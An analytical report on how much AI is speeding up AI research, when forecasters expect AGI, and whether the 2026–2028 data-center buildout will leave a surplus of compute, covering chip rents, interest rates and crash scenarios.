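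Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, has modeled why writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. For a tenfold gain in labor, AI would have to help with nearly everything researchers do.

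OpenAI's researchers give AI agents a growing range of work, with mixed results. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which the company published in November, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these percentages do not measure how much of OpenAI's research AI could do.

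OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep up with these measures. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", but warned that research has many potential bottlenecks. People still choose the priorities and judge the results.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. AI wrote most of the code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and more investment in the organization. At the end of November, though, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in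 recent gains, The News International reported. He may have meant newer work than the October report covered, but he gave no figure that would show whether he did.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

A lab needs to know which experiments to run as well as how to write the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the skill of choosing experiments separately. It gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. Participants could only propose experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran every participant's experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time.

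At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it could typically match the expert's result in less than half the chip time. With only eight problems, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much to run as the experts did.

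The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. AI has thus become much quicker at reaching results that experts can also reach. But performance measured by the best result a model reached, however much compute it used, doubled every 14.6 months both before and after December 2025.

The problems also had quick, measurable answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research before any experiment was run. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would get 50% and other researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. An AI that can run experiments efficiently may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running.

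These results make it likely that AI is speeding up research at some labs, though probably by different amounts. They don't show that the speed-up will keep growing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's findings as a sign that AI could be improving itself without much human help within a year. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But he acknowledges that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump caused by one unusually good model, Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace.

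METR's tests of public models can't easily settle this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Storm's case against scaling

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in late 2025 that larger language models will never become AGI. He wrote that these models complete text by matching patterns and have no proper model of the world, so they will keep making mistakes, especially when a problem differs from their training data. More chips can make the mistakes rarer without removing their cause.

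Storm also thinks that test scores exaggerate progress. He cites work by the computer scientist Niloofar Mireshghallah in which models kept improving on a math test, improved more slowly at coding, and made only slow progress on a complex task about privacy and what other people know, which was harder to prepare for. If labs can train models only where answers are easy to check, AI could become superhuman at mathematics and still be unsafe to leave alone with a patient or a legal case. Most jobs would still need people because AI would make mistakes, however many data centers companies built.

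Results from 2026 have weakened several of Storm's premises. He wrote that language models can't reason reliably and never will, but they have since produced long, original proofs that computers have verified. He expected coding progress to slow, but in seven months OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks, many of which involve code. He also warned that models would deteriorate as they learned from text written by other models. This can happen when errors go uncorrected, but labs can discard AI-written proofs and programs that fail a test, and models have continued to improve.

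His argument about unreliable work has held up better. GPT-6 Astra misread an experiment, which is the kind of mistake he described, and even the best models failed Epoch's standard for employees. A defender of Storm could add that the breakthroughs of 2026 came from reasoning, tools and teams of agents as well as larger models, so they don't prove that scaling alone was the right strategy. That is a fair point, but it is better evidence that AGI may not come from the largest training run than that AGI is out of reach.

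### Data, energy and other bottlenecks

Bengio and colleagues are more cautious than Storm. In February 2026 they wrote that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop because of bottlenecks such as data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. They also listed simple things that models still did badly, such as counting objects in a picture, working out how things are arranged in space and correcting their own basic mistakes during long tasks.

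METR's findings make the third course more likely than it looked in February. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Agents can also complete longer tasks, which suggests that models recover from errors more often than they did.

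Energy is still a bottleneck. Amazon and Microsoft were short of power in late 2025, and chips may arrive in 2027 faster than data centers can take them. A power shortage limits both training and the number of agents a lab can run, so better coding agents alone won't fix it. Data is more scarce in some fields than others. Labs can create new problems in mathematics and programming almost without limit, but they have no comparably easy source of examples of good medical or managerial judgment.

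### What needs more data centers?

Only some of the remaining obstacles to AGI require a larger buildout.

| Obstacle | Would more compute help? |
|---|---|
| Errors in prediction | Yes, but each 11% cut takes ten times the effective compute |
| Too few agents, or too little time to reason | Yes, directly |
| Too few experiments | Yes, though better choices reduce the number needed |
| Remembering and learning from earlier jobs | Somewhat, but labs probably need better methods |
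| Judging work that no program can check | Somewhat, but labs also need better methods or expert feedback |

AI research uses a lot of compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, Udinmwen reports. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs of the models it released.

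Cotra's formula shows why labs would still want more chips if AI did most of the research. Ten times the labor makes algorithms improve about 3.2 times as fast if experimental compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. TasteVal offers a partial substitute for more chips, since an AI that needs half as much chip time per result has the same effect as a chip twice as fast. But a single H100 is tiny compared with what a frontier lab uses, and nobody has shown that the same savings are possible in a lab's largest experiments.

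Faster research could also make the newest data centers less important for reaching AGI. If algorithms improved three times as fast as Epoch's estimate, they would multiply effective compute by 2.8 × 2.8 × 2.8, or about 22, each year. That is faster than the old growth rate of 13 times a year, even if labs trained on the same number of chips. Good ideas get harder to find, so labs could sustain this pace for long only with a rapidly growing supply of AI labor. If they sustained it until they reached AGI, data centers that opened afterward would have contributed nothing to its invention, and their owners would depend on customers paying to run it.

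## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how good is their record?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI scenarios and forecasts, thinks AI may be able to do all white-collar work before the end of 2027. The median expert in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute expects AGI around 2050, if it arrives this century. A data center that opens in 2028 could therefore be too late to help invent AGI, or two decades too early to run it.

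### What each forecast predicts

The survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly. The AI must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every desk occupation, and cost at most five times as much as human labor. Panelists predicted when more than half of them would agree that such an AI exists.

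The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047 under the same assumption.

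The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a lab would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

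OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), such a system could set its own research questions, while OpenAI's existing "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks. Reaching this target would not necessarily produce AGI.

*AI predictions for 2027* (2026), part of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, lists nine forecasts. One is just "AGI 2027.", with no definition of AGI. About 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and their combined estimate in early December 2026 was April 2030.

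| Forecaster | When | What it predicts | Method | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that affordable AI beats top professionals at desk work | Survey of experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Models and judgment | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | Models and judgment | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
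| State of AI Report | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | Judgment | 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Company target | March 2028 |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | One AI that passes four tests, including one with a robot | Combined public forecasts | April 2030 |

### How much do definitions matter?

Suppose that in 2028 a lab announces an AI that does AI research better than the lab's best scientists. It answers exam questions and programming problems almost perfectly, and people who talk to it for two hours can't tell it from a human. But it has never controlled a robot, and it is only an average lawyer. It would meet OpenAI's target and count as a superhuman AI researcher, but it would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition because it does not outperform top lawyers.

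If its developers then taught it law and every other desk job, and sold it cheaply enough, it would meet that definition too. It would still fail Metaculus's full criteria, which also appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* and require the AI to control a robot that can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. The other tests are a two-hour conversation, a set of exam questions, and coding problems like those in job interviews. An AI with good robot hands might pass all four tests and still be worse than most accountants at much of their work.

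The choice of average also affects the forecast date. Manifold, where people bet with play money, has shown an expected date of 2036 for the same question. That figure is a mean, so a small chance of a very late date can move it by years. For example, a 90% chance of 2030 and a 10% chance of 2100 give a mean of 2037.

Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert survey. The AI Futures Project's white-collar AI must outperform top experts at virtually everything, which is harder than reaching the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the survey's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

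Some of the gap exists because the survey requires the AI to be affordable and on sale, and requires most panelists to agree. The experts also answered six months before METR published its findings on Anthropic. These differences might account for a few years of the gap. The rest is a real disagreement about how quickly AI will improve outside AI research.

### Surveys and the length of tasks

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The group asked other researchers the same question about occupations instead of tasks, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

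Experts' forecasts can also be hard to reconcile with recent trends. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey, the best AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. Task length would have to double 2.4 times in about four years to reach that, or once every 20 months. Even METR's older estimate was one doubling every seven months. Before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes.

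A forecaster can instead assume that the length of tasks keeps doubling at a steady pace. The choice of pace matters a great deal. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's more recent figure is 3.5 months. Starting from the result for Mythos in May 2026, these rates give the following dates for tasks that take a person a month or a year of full-time work:

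| Doubling time | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | August 2029 | September 2031 |
| 135 days | June 2028 | October 2029 |
| 3.5 months | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The dates in the table are rough because it applies doubling times that METR measured at 50% success to tasks completed with 80% success. Its weakest assumption is that one of these task lengths corresponds to AGI. METR tests mostly software tasks with clear results, and an AI could complete a year-long programming task without being able to run a school. Even for programming, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead are unsure which task length would let a lab do without human programmers, or whether any would (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

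### Models of research speed-up

They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the speed-up is 2. In their simple version, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so the time left is

months left = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the speed-up today, U is the speed-up at which a lab would rather lose its programmers than its AI, and D is the number of months u − 1 takes to double. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's founders, estimated u at 2, U at 20 and D at five months. With those values, the formula gives 21 months, or May 2028. That agrees with his forecast in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

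The date depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If D is 3.5 months, which fits surveys of Anthropic's staff better, programmers become dispensable in November 2027. If AI made programmers only 4% faster in August 2026, which Kokotajlo considers close to the lower bound, they don't become dispensable until spring 2030.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the project's forecasts. AI's 80% share of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate is about 0.7, which gives a speed-up of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' full model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

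The project kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in half of these a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. This method is shaky because such a large surprise could mean the model is wrong, and its few matching runs would then be a poor guide to what happens next. The project acknowledges that it does not know why the model failed. Its simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

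February 2027 looks much too early. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, but a system that sets its own research questions would have to be good at it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the last step of the project's argument. METR studied AI research, so its findings are no evidence that an AI that excels at research will soon surpass experts in every other field. Such an AI might need data from those fields that takes years to collect. He also thinks a larger supply of chips for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI caused 40% of it instead of 80%, the speed-up from AI would be a factor of about 1.4.

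Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He expects such an AI to lead quickly to AI that can do everything else, the step Tadepalli doubts.

### How did earlier forecasts turn out?

Forecasters have recently underestimated measurable AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

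| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
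| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company (the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario) | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most panelists but still expected FrontierMath scores to take until 2030 to reach 97%. He says he erred partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He says he also failed to appreciate that a score can rise from 10% to 20% as easily as from 2% to 4% when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale.

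The errors went in both directions. Todd predicted that frontier AI companies would have $225 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $130 billion in late November. He and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI found that the median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close to the actual scores.

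Bold public predictions have done much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five that had come due by September. Four were wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, so the sample is small and far from random. It also marks predictions wrong if they come true late. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, and this happened at the leading labs a year late.

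The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts ranged from lawsuits to video games, so this record is little help in judging the forecast "AGI 2027".

### Does underestimating benchmarks mean underestimating AGI?

Someone who was wrong about benchmarks may still be right about AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But a forecaster can expect AI to do very well on tests and still think AGI is decades away, because the tests leave out most of what makes jobs difficult. This is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize. Erdil has argued that AGI will take several decades, and a FrontierMath score of 94% does not refute that forecast.

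Revenue is also an imperfect guide, because a company may pay for AI that makes each programmer twice as productive and still need all of them. The 2026 results should therefore change the minds of people who expected AGI late because they thought models would improve slowly. People who doubt that test results carry over to ordinary work have more reason to look at Epoch's trials on its own employees' tasks, which AI has not yet passed.

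Since 2022, superforecasters seem to have doubled their estimate of the chance of AGI by mid-century, while hardly changing their estimate for 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and roughly 75% by 2100. The 2026 survey implies about 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The questions differed, however, because the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree that AGI exists.

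Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus when AGI would arrive. In February 2025 their estimate was April 2030. By October 2025 it had moved to October 2033, and by December 2026 it was back at April 2030. Because the estimate can move three and a half years in eight months, it is a weak basis for deciding whether to build a data center in 2029 or 2030.

### What do interest rates imply?

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected AGI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill them have no reason to save. In both cases, lenders would demand higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

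A standard formula links the real rate r to expected growth:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here g is the yearly growth in people's spending, ρ measures their impatience, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a similar model, in which 30% growth after transformative AI arrives leads to interest rates of about 35%.

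Investors are uncertain, so bond yields would rise much less than that in advance. Suppose there is a probability p that, well before a bond matures, AI either kills people or makes them so rich that the bond's payment hardly matters to them. Investors then value the bond only for the other cases, so its price falls by a fraction p. If the bond matures in T years, this raises its yield by about −ln(1 − p)/T.

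| Probability that AI transforms everything before the bond matures | Increase in 10-year yield | Increase in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) put the real interest rate in May 2023 at 1.2% for one year and 1.6% for 30 years, and called the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years. That overstates the evidence, because the one-year rate depends mostly on what people expect in the next year. The 30-year rate is more informative, and by late 2025 it had risen to around 2.5%. If expectations of AGI explained the whole rise, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of a transformation within 30 years by about 24 percentage points. But governments were also borrowing heavily, and AI investment pushes rates up by increasing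 the demand for funds, so expectations of AGI probably explain only a small part of the rise.

The 10-year real rate was just under 2% in late 2025 and has not since risen by nearly the seven points that a 50% chance of transformation within ten years would require. Either bond investors reject the AI Futures Project's forecast, or they don't think AI that can do all white-collar work would change most people's lives that quickly.

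The second possibility points to the argument's main weakness. Interest rates depend on how rich savers expect to become, and AGI might enrich only the owners of AI companies. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI have a reason to save more, which would lower rates. Regulation or a shortage of electricity could also delay rapid growth for years after AGI exists.

Investors could be wrong, as the superforecasters were about FrontierMath. People who expect AGI soon may have too little money to move the bond market, and a bet against 30-year bonds can lose money for years before it pays off. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors don't expect an economic transformation soon, but much weaker evidence that AGI is far away.

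Share prices are harder to interpret. AGI would raise profits at some companies and destroy them at others, and higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today. Investors in 2026 have paid high prices for shares in AI companies, but they could do the same if they expected only very profitable software.

### Would a fall in spending come before AGI?

SemiAnalysis expects spending on AI chips to fall in 2028, but that is not a forecast of a stock market crash. MacCarthy and Ben Thompson expect the boom to end in a recession but don't name a year.

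Bond prices can be used to estimate roughly how likely a heavily indebted company is to fail. In 2025 CoreWeave paid an interest rate about four percentage points higher than Meta's. If lenders lose 60 cents of every dollar when a borrower defaults, a default risk of 6.7% a year, or about 29% over five years, would justify that difference. The true risk is probably lower, because investors also want to be paid for bearing uncertainty. One neocloud could also fail without a wider crash.

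A fall in spending in 2028 would come too late to prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. It could delay the general AI that Metaculus forecasters expect in 2030, because labs would have fewer new chips in the two years before then. If AGI comes in 2050, owners of chips bought in 2028 will have had to replace them three times by then as they wore out.

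## Could both outcomes happen, or neither?

Both outcomes could happen, and so could neither. Each of the four combinations would come about in a different way.

| | AGI | No AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Surplus of compute** | AGI needs few chips, builders overshoot, or governments restrict its use | Progress or adoption stalls while chips already on order keep arriving |
| **No surplus of compute** | AI does work worth far more than a chip costs, and supply takes years to catch up | Ordinary uses, such as help with programming, fill the data centers |

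### What could a chip-hour be worth?

Suppose an AGI running on one chip does an hour of work that would otherwise cost a company $50. The company would pay up to $50 for that hour, minus its other costs. If checking the work costs $10 and the lab that made the model keeps half of the remaining $40, that leaves $20 to rent the chip. That is almost twice the hourly rent of a B300 in late November 2026 and about ten times the full cost of $1.90.

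At $20 an hour, a chip that ran all year would earn about $175,000. Its share of the rack and site in the earlier example costs $62,500, so the owner would recover that amount in a little over four months. Companies would order as many chips as they could, but rents would stay high until the chips arrived.

The result depends on how many chips the AGI needs. If it took ten chips to do the same hour of work, only $2 would be left for each chip-hour, which barely covers the full cost, so such an AGI would do little to raise rents.

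The value of the work would also fall as AI did more of it. If the 120 gigawatts that Morgan Stanley expects in 2028 powered only GB300s, they would provide about 500 billion chip-hours a year. At one hour of work per chip-hour, that equals the work of 250 million full-time employees, far more than the United States has, and companies would not pay $50 for every one of those hours.

### Could the labs outbid everyone else?

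Rents could rise well before AGI arrives if the frontier labs earn more from each chip than other customers do. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel made this argument in August 2026 in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation). Dylan Patel gives prices in dollars per megawatt per year, converted in the table to dollars per hour for a GB300.

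| Per megawatt per year | Per chip-hour | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| $10–15 million | $2.40–3.60 | The usual cost of renting compute |
| $25–50 million | $6–12 | What the labs may have to pay to get most new compute in 2028 |
| $50 million | $12 | The most Anthropic had earned from its compute |
| $100 million | $24 | What the labs could earn if nothing held them back |

At the usual price, almost anyone can make money by renting a rack, downloading an open model and selling its output. The labs have to outbid these renters, and they can because their models earn more. Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to grow from about 2 gigawatts each at the start of 2026 to more than 5 each by the end, and to take 40–50% of new compute in 2027. To reach a combined 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, they would need 70–80% of that year's new compute. He considers this very aggressive and thinks they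 could get it only by paying much more.

He still expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027. Most builders can't borrow until a customer signs a contract, so they agree on a price long before the chips run. SpaceX could charge more because it had built its data centers first.

Contracts support this distinction. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that CoreWeave gets about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, but $9.7–18.7 million on five-year contracts. A five-year contract at $15 million a year would cost the same in total as a series of short contracts that started at $40 million in the first year and averaged $8.75 million in the other four, or about $2.10 per chip-hour. That rate is close to full cost, so the long contracts suggest that buyers and sellers expect rents to fall a long way. The estimate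 is rough, because owners also accept less in return for a guaranteed income, and Microsoft signed the cheapest of these contracts in late 2025, when rents were low.

Patel's argument looks somewhat weaker than it did in August. OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing, and Anthropic has cut its token prices and is giving up 50,000 H200s. He also warned that the labs would earn less per megawatt if they could not release their best models, and Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models.

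### How could AGI coexist with a surplus?

Better algorithms could reduce the number of chips AGI needs. If they cut the compute for each task by 90%, the price of a task would also fall by 90% at the same rent. With a price elasticity of 0.7, people would then buy five times as many tasks and need only half the chips. Rents would have to fall by 63% to keep every chip in use. With an elasticity of 1.5, people would want 32 times as many tasks at the same rent, which would take about three times as many chips, so rents would more than double if the supply of chips didn't grow.

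A 63% fall from the B300's $10.85 would leave a rent of about $4, still well above full cost. If the supply of compute also quadrupled and demand did not grow for any other reason, the rent would fall below 60 cents. But AGI could do many jobs that current models can't. If people wanted four times as many tasks done at the old price, that would offset the extra supply.

AGI could also lead to a surplus by making chips so profitable that companies build too many factories. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a $6 billion investment in chip factories adds enough capacity to make an additional gigawatt of chips every year, and that each gigawatt brings in about $100 billion of AI revenue a year. Over five years, the factories' output would earn more than $1 trillion. Much of this would go to data centers, electricity and research, but investors would still have an enormous incentive to build. Dylan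 Patel replied that the suppliers of chipmaking machines respond slowly to demand. Factories ordered in the first year of AGI might therefore open several years later, all at about the same time, and turn a severe shortage into a surplus.

Competition between AGI labs would not by itself create a surplus of compute. If five companies sold equally good AGI, its price would fall toward the cost of running it and the labs' profits would shrink, but people would use more of it and keep the chips busy. Chip owners would lose money only if they had more chips than those users needed.

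### A surplus without AGI

AI sales could slow while chips ordered during the shortage are still arriving. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, think companies are already becoming more cautious. Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineers from using advanced AI tools because of concerns about risk, cost and productivity. Other companies are switching to cheaper open models. The Bank of England estimates that AI has added only 0.1–0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024.

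They also cite a Gartner estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The gap is smaller than it looks, because equipment bought in 2030 will earn most of its revenue later. If companies spread the spending evenly over five years and the equipment lasts five years, the equipment will have lost about half its value, or $3.5 trillion, by the end of 2030. The revenue would just cover that loss but leave almost nothing for electricity, staff or profit.

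MacCarthy and Klaus believe that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and that labs should therefore spend less on training and more on inference. Epoch's tests on its own work suggest that companies would give models more tasks if they were more reliable. If so, cutting back on training could also limit demand for inference.

### Neither AGI nor a surplus

Ordinary AI use could fill the data centers without any model reaching AGI. To cover the full cost of 120 gigawatts of data centers, their owners would need about $950 billion a year. If half of what customers pay for AI goes to compute, they would have to spend about $1.9 trillion a year, or $1,900 for each of a billion people. That is almost 15 times what OpenAI and Anthropic take in now, although revenue from advertising and other cloud services would cover part of it.

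A surplus is also less likely if companies build less. In November 2026, American voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. MacCarthy and Klaus quote Paul Kedrosky as saying that such opposition might save AI companies "from themselves". If companies planned 1,000 data centers but had customers for only 100, local bans could prevent some of the other 900. The owners of existing data centers would benefit most, because they would face fewer competitors.

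### What would a crash do to AI research?

A crash would reduce the money labs have for compute, but it would also make compute cheaper. If a lab's budget halved while rental prices fell by three-quarters, it could rent twice as much compute as before.

On LessWrong, an online forum where many users worry about the dangers of AI, Remmelt (2025) argued in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash would weaken the labs and give their opponents a chance to win restrictions. Vladimir Nesov replied that labs can quickly cut their spending on training and research, while data centers need years of use to pay for themselves. He therefore expected a slowdown to mostly hurt cloud companies, and thought it might leave the labs no worse off. He thought the labs' main danger was losing the support of the technology giants.

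Remmelt accepted the point and added another worry, that a crash could help bring about AGI. Researchers would have cheap chips for at least three years and less pressure to release products. Many would also have concluded that enlarging current models was a dead end, so they might invent designs that need less data and compute.

Other replies were about whether a crash would happen. Knight Lee gave a 25% chance of a cascading crash and a 50% chance that spending on AI research would halve at some point before AGI. Lee expected that even if many AI companies failed, people would keep using AI and larger companies would buy the failed ones. Mitchell Porter thought that Google had enough money to survive and that rich backers could rescue other labs. A user called Polar said that if models stopped improving quickly, investors could withdraw and labs could cut costs, which would slow improvement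 further.

Remmelt also bet on a crash by the end of 2026, staking $5,000 against $25,000, which implies a one-in-six chance. Remmelt and Marcus explain in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that he would win if at least two of three things happened: OpenAI's yearly revenue fell below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's fell below $400 million, and Nvidia's data center revenue fell below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Both labs have earned far more than those amounts, so Remmelt has lost.

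Nesov's argument has held up better, but the labs now have less freedom to cut their spending. Anthropic must pay for much of its contracted capacity even if it doesn't use it, so rivals and independent researchers without such contracts would gain more from low rents for compute.

The largest training runs would probably still grow more slowly. If training compute stayed flat for two years and only algorithms improved, effective compute would grow about eightfold at Epoch's rates, an increase that normally takes ten months. A two-year freeze would therefore set the labs back about 14 months. The delay would be shorter if cheap chips allowed more experiments, and longer if labs had to lay off many researchers.

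### How long would cheap chips stay useful?

Suppose a new chip uses as much power as an old one and rents for its full cost of $1.90. The old chip's rent would fall to its running costs of about 30 cents once the new chip did a little over six times as much work. If chips improve by 40% a year, as Epoch estimates, this would take about five and a half years. Dylan Patel says new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If a generation takes two years, the old chip would reach that point in less than three years.

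Chips that were new at the start of 2027 would stop being useful between late 2029 and mid-2032, according to the estimates. If a crash came at the start of 2029, they would have between eight months and three and a half years of use left. The higher figure seems more likely, because companies would buy few new chips during a surplus and the old ones would face less competition. Remmelt's guess of three years is therefore reasonable, but a research project that needed five years of cheap compute would probably have to replace its chips.

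### Could policy leave chips idle?

Even if AI worked well, governments or labs could leave chips idle by slowing its development. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress but said this "does not mean halting model training". SK hynix shares fell more than 5% on the next trading day. Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund company Global X, told 财联社 that slower research could help companies earn more from what they had already built (*“AI领头羊”放慢节奏影响几何？*, 2026).

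In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause but proposes laws that could slow the labs. According to Parekh, government or licensed testers could block a model's training as well as its release. Labs would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for now (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

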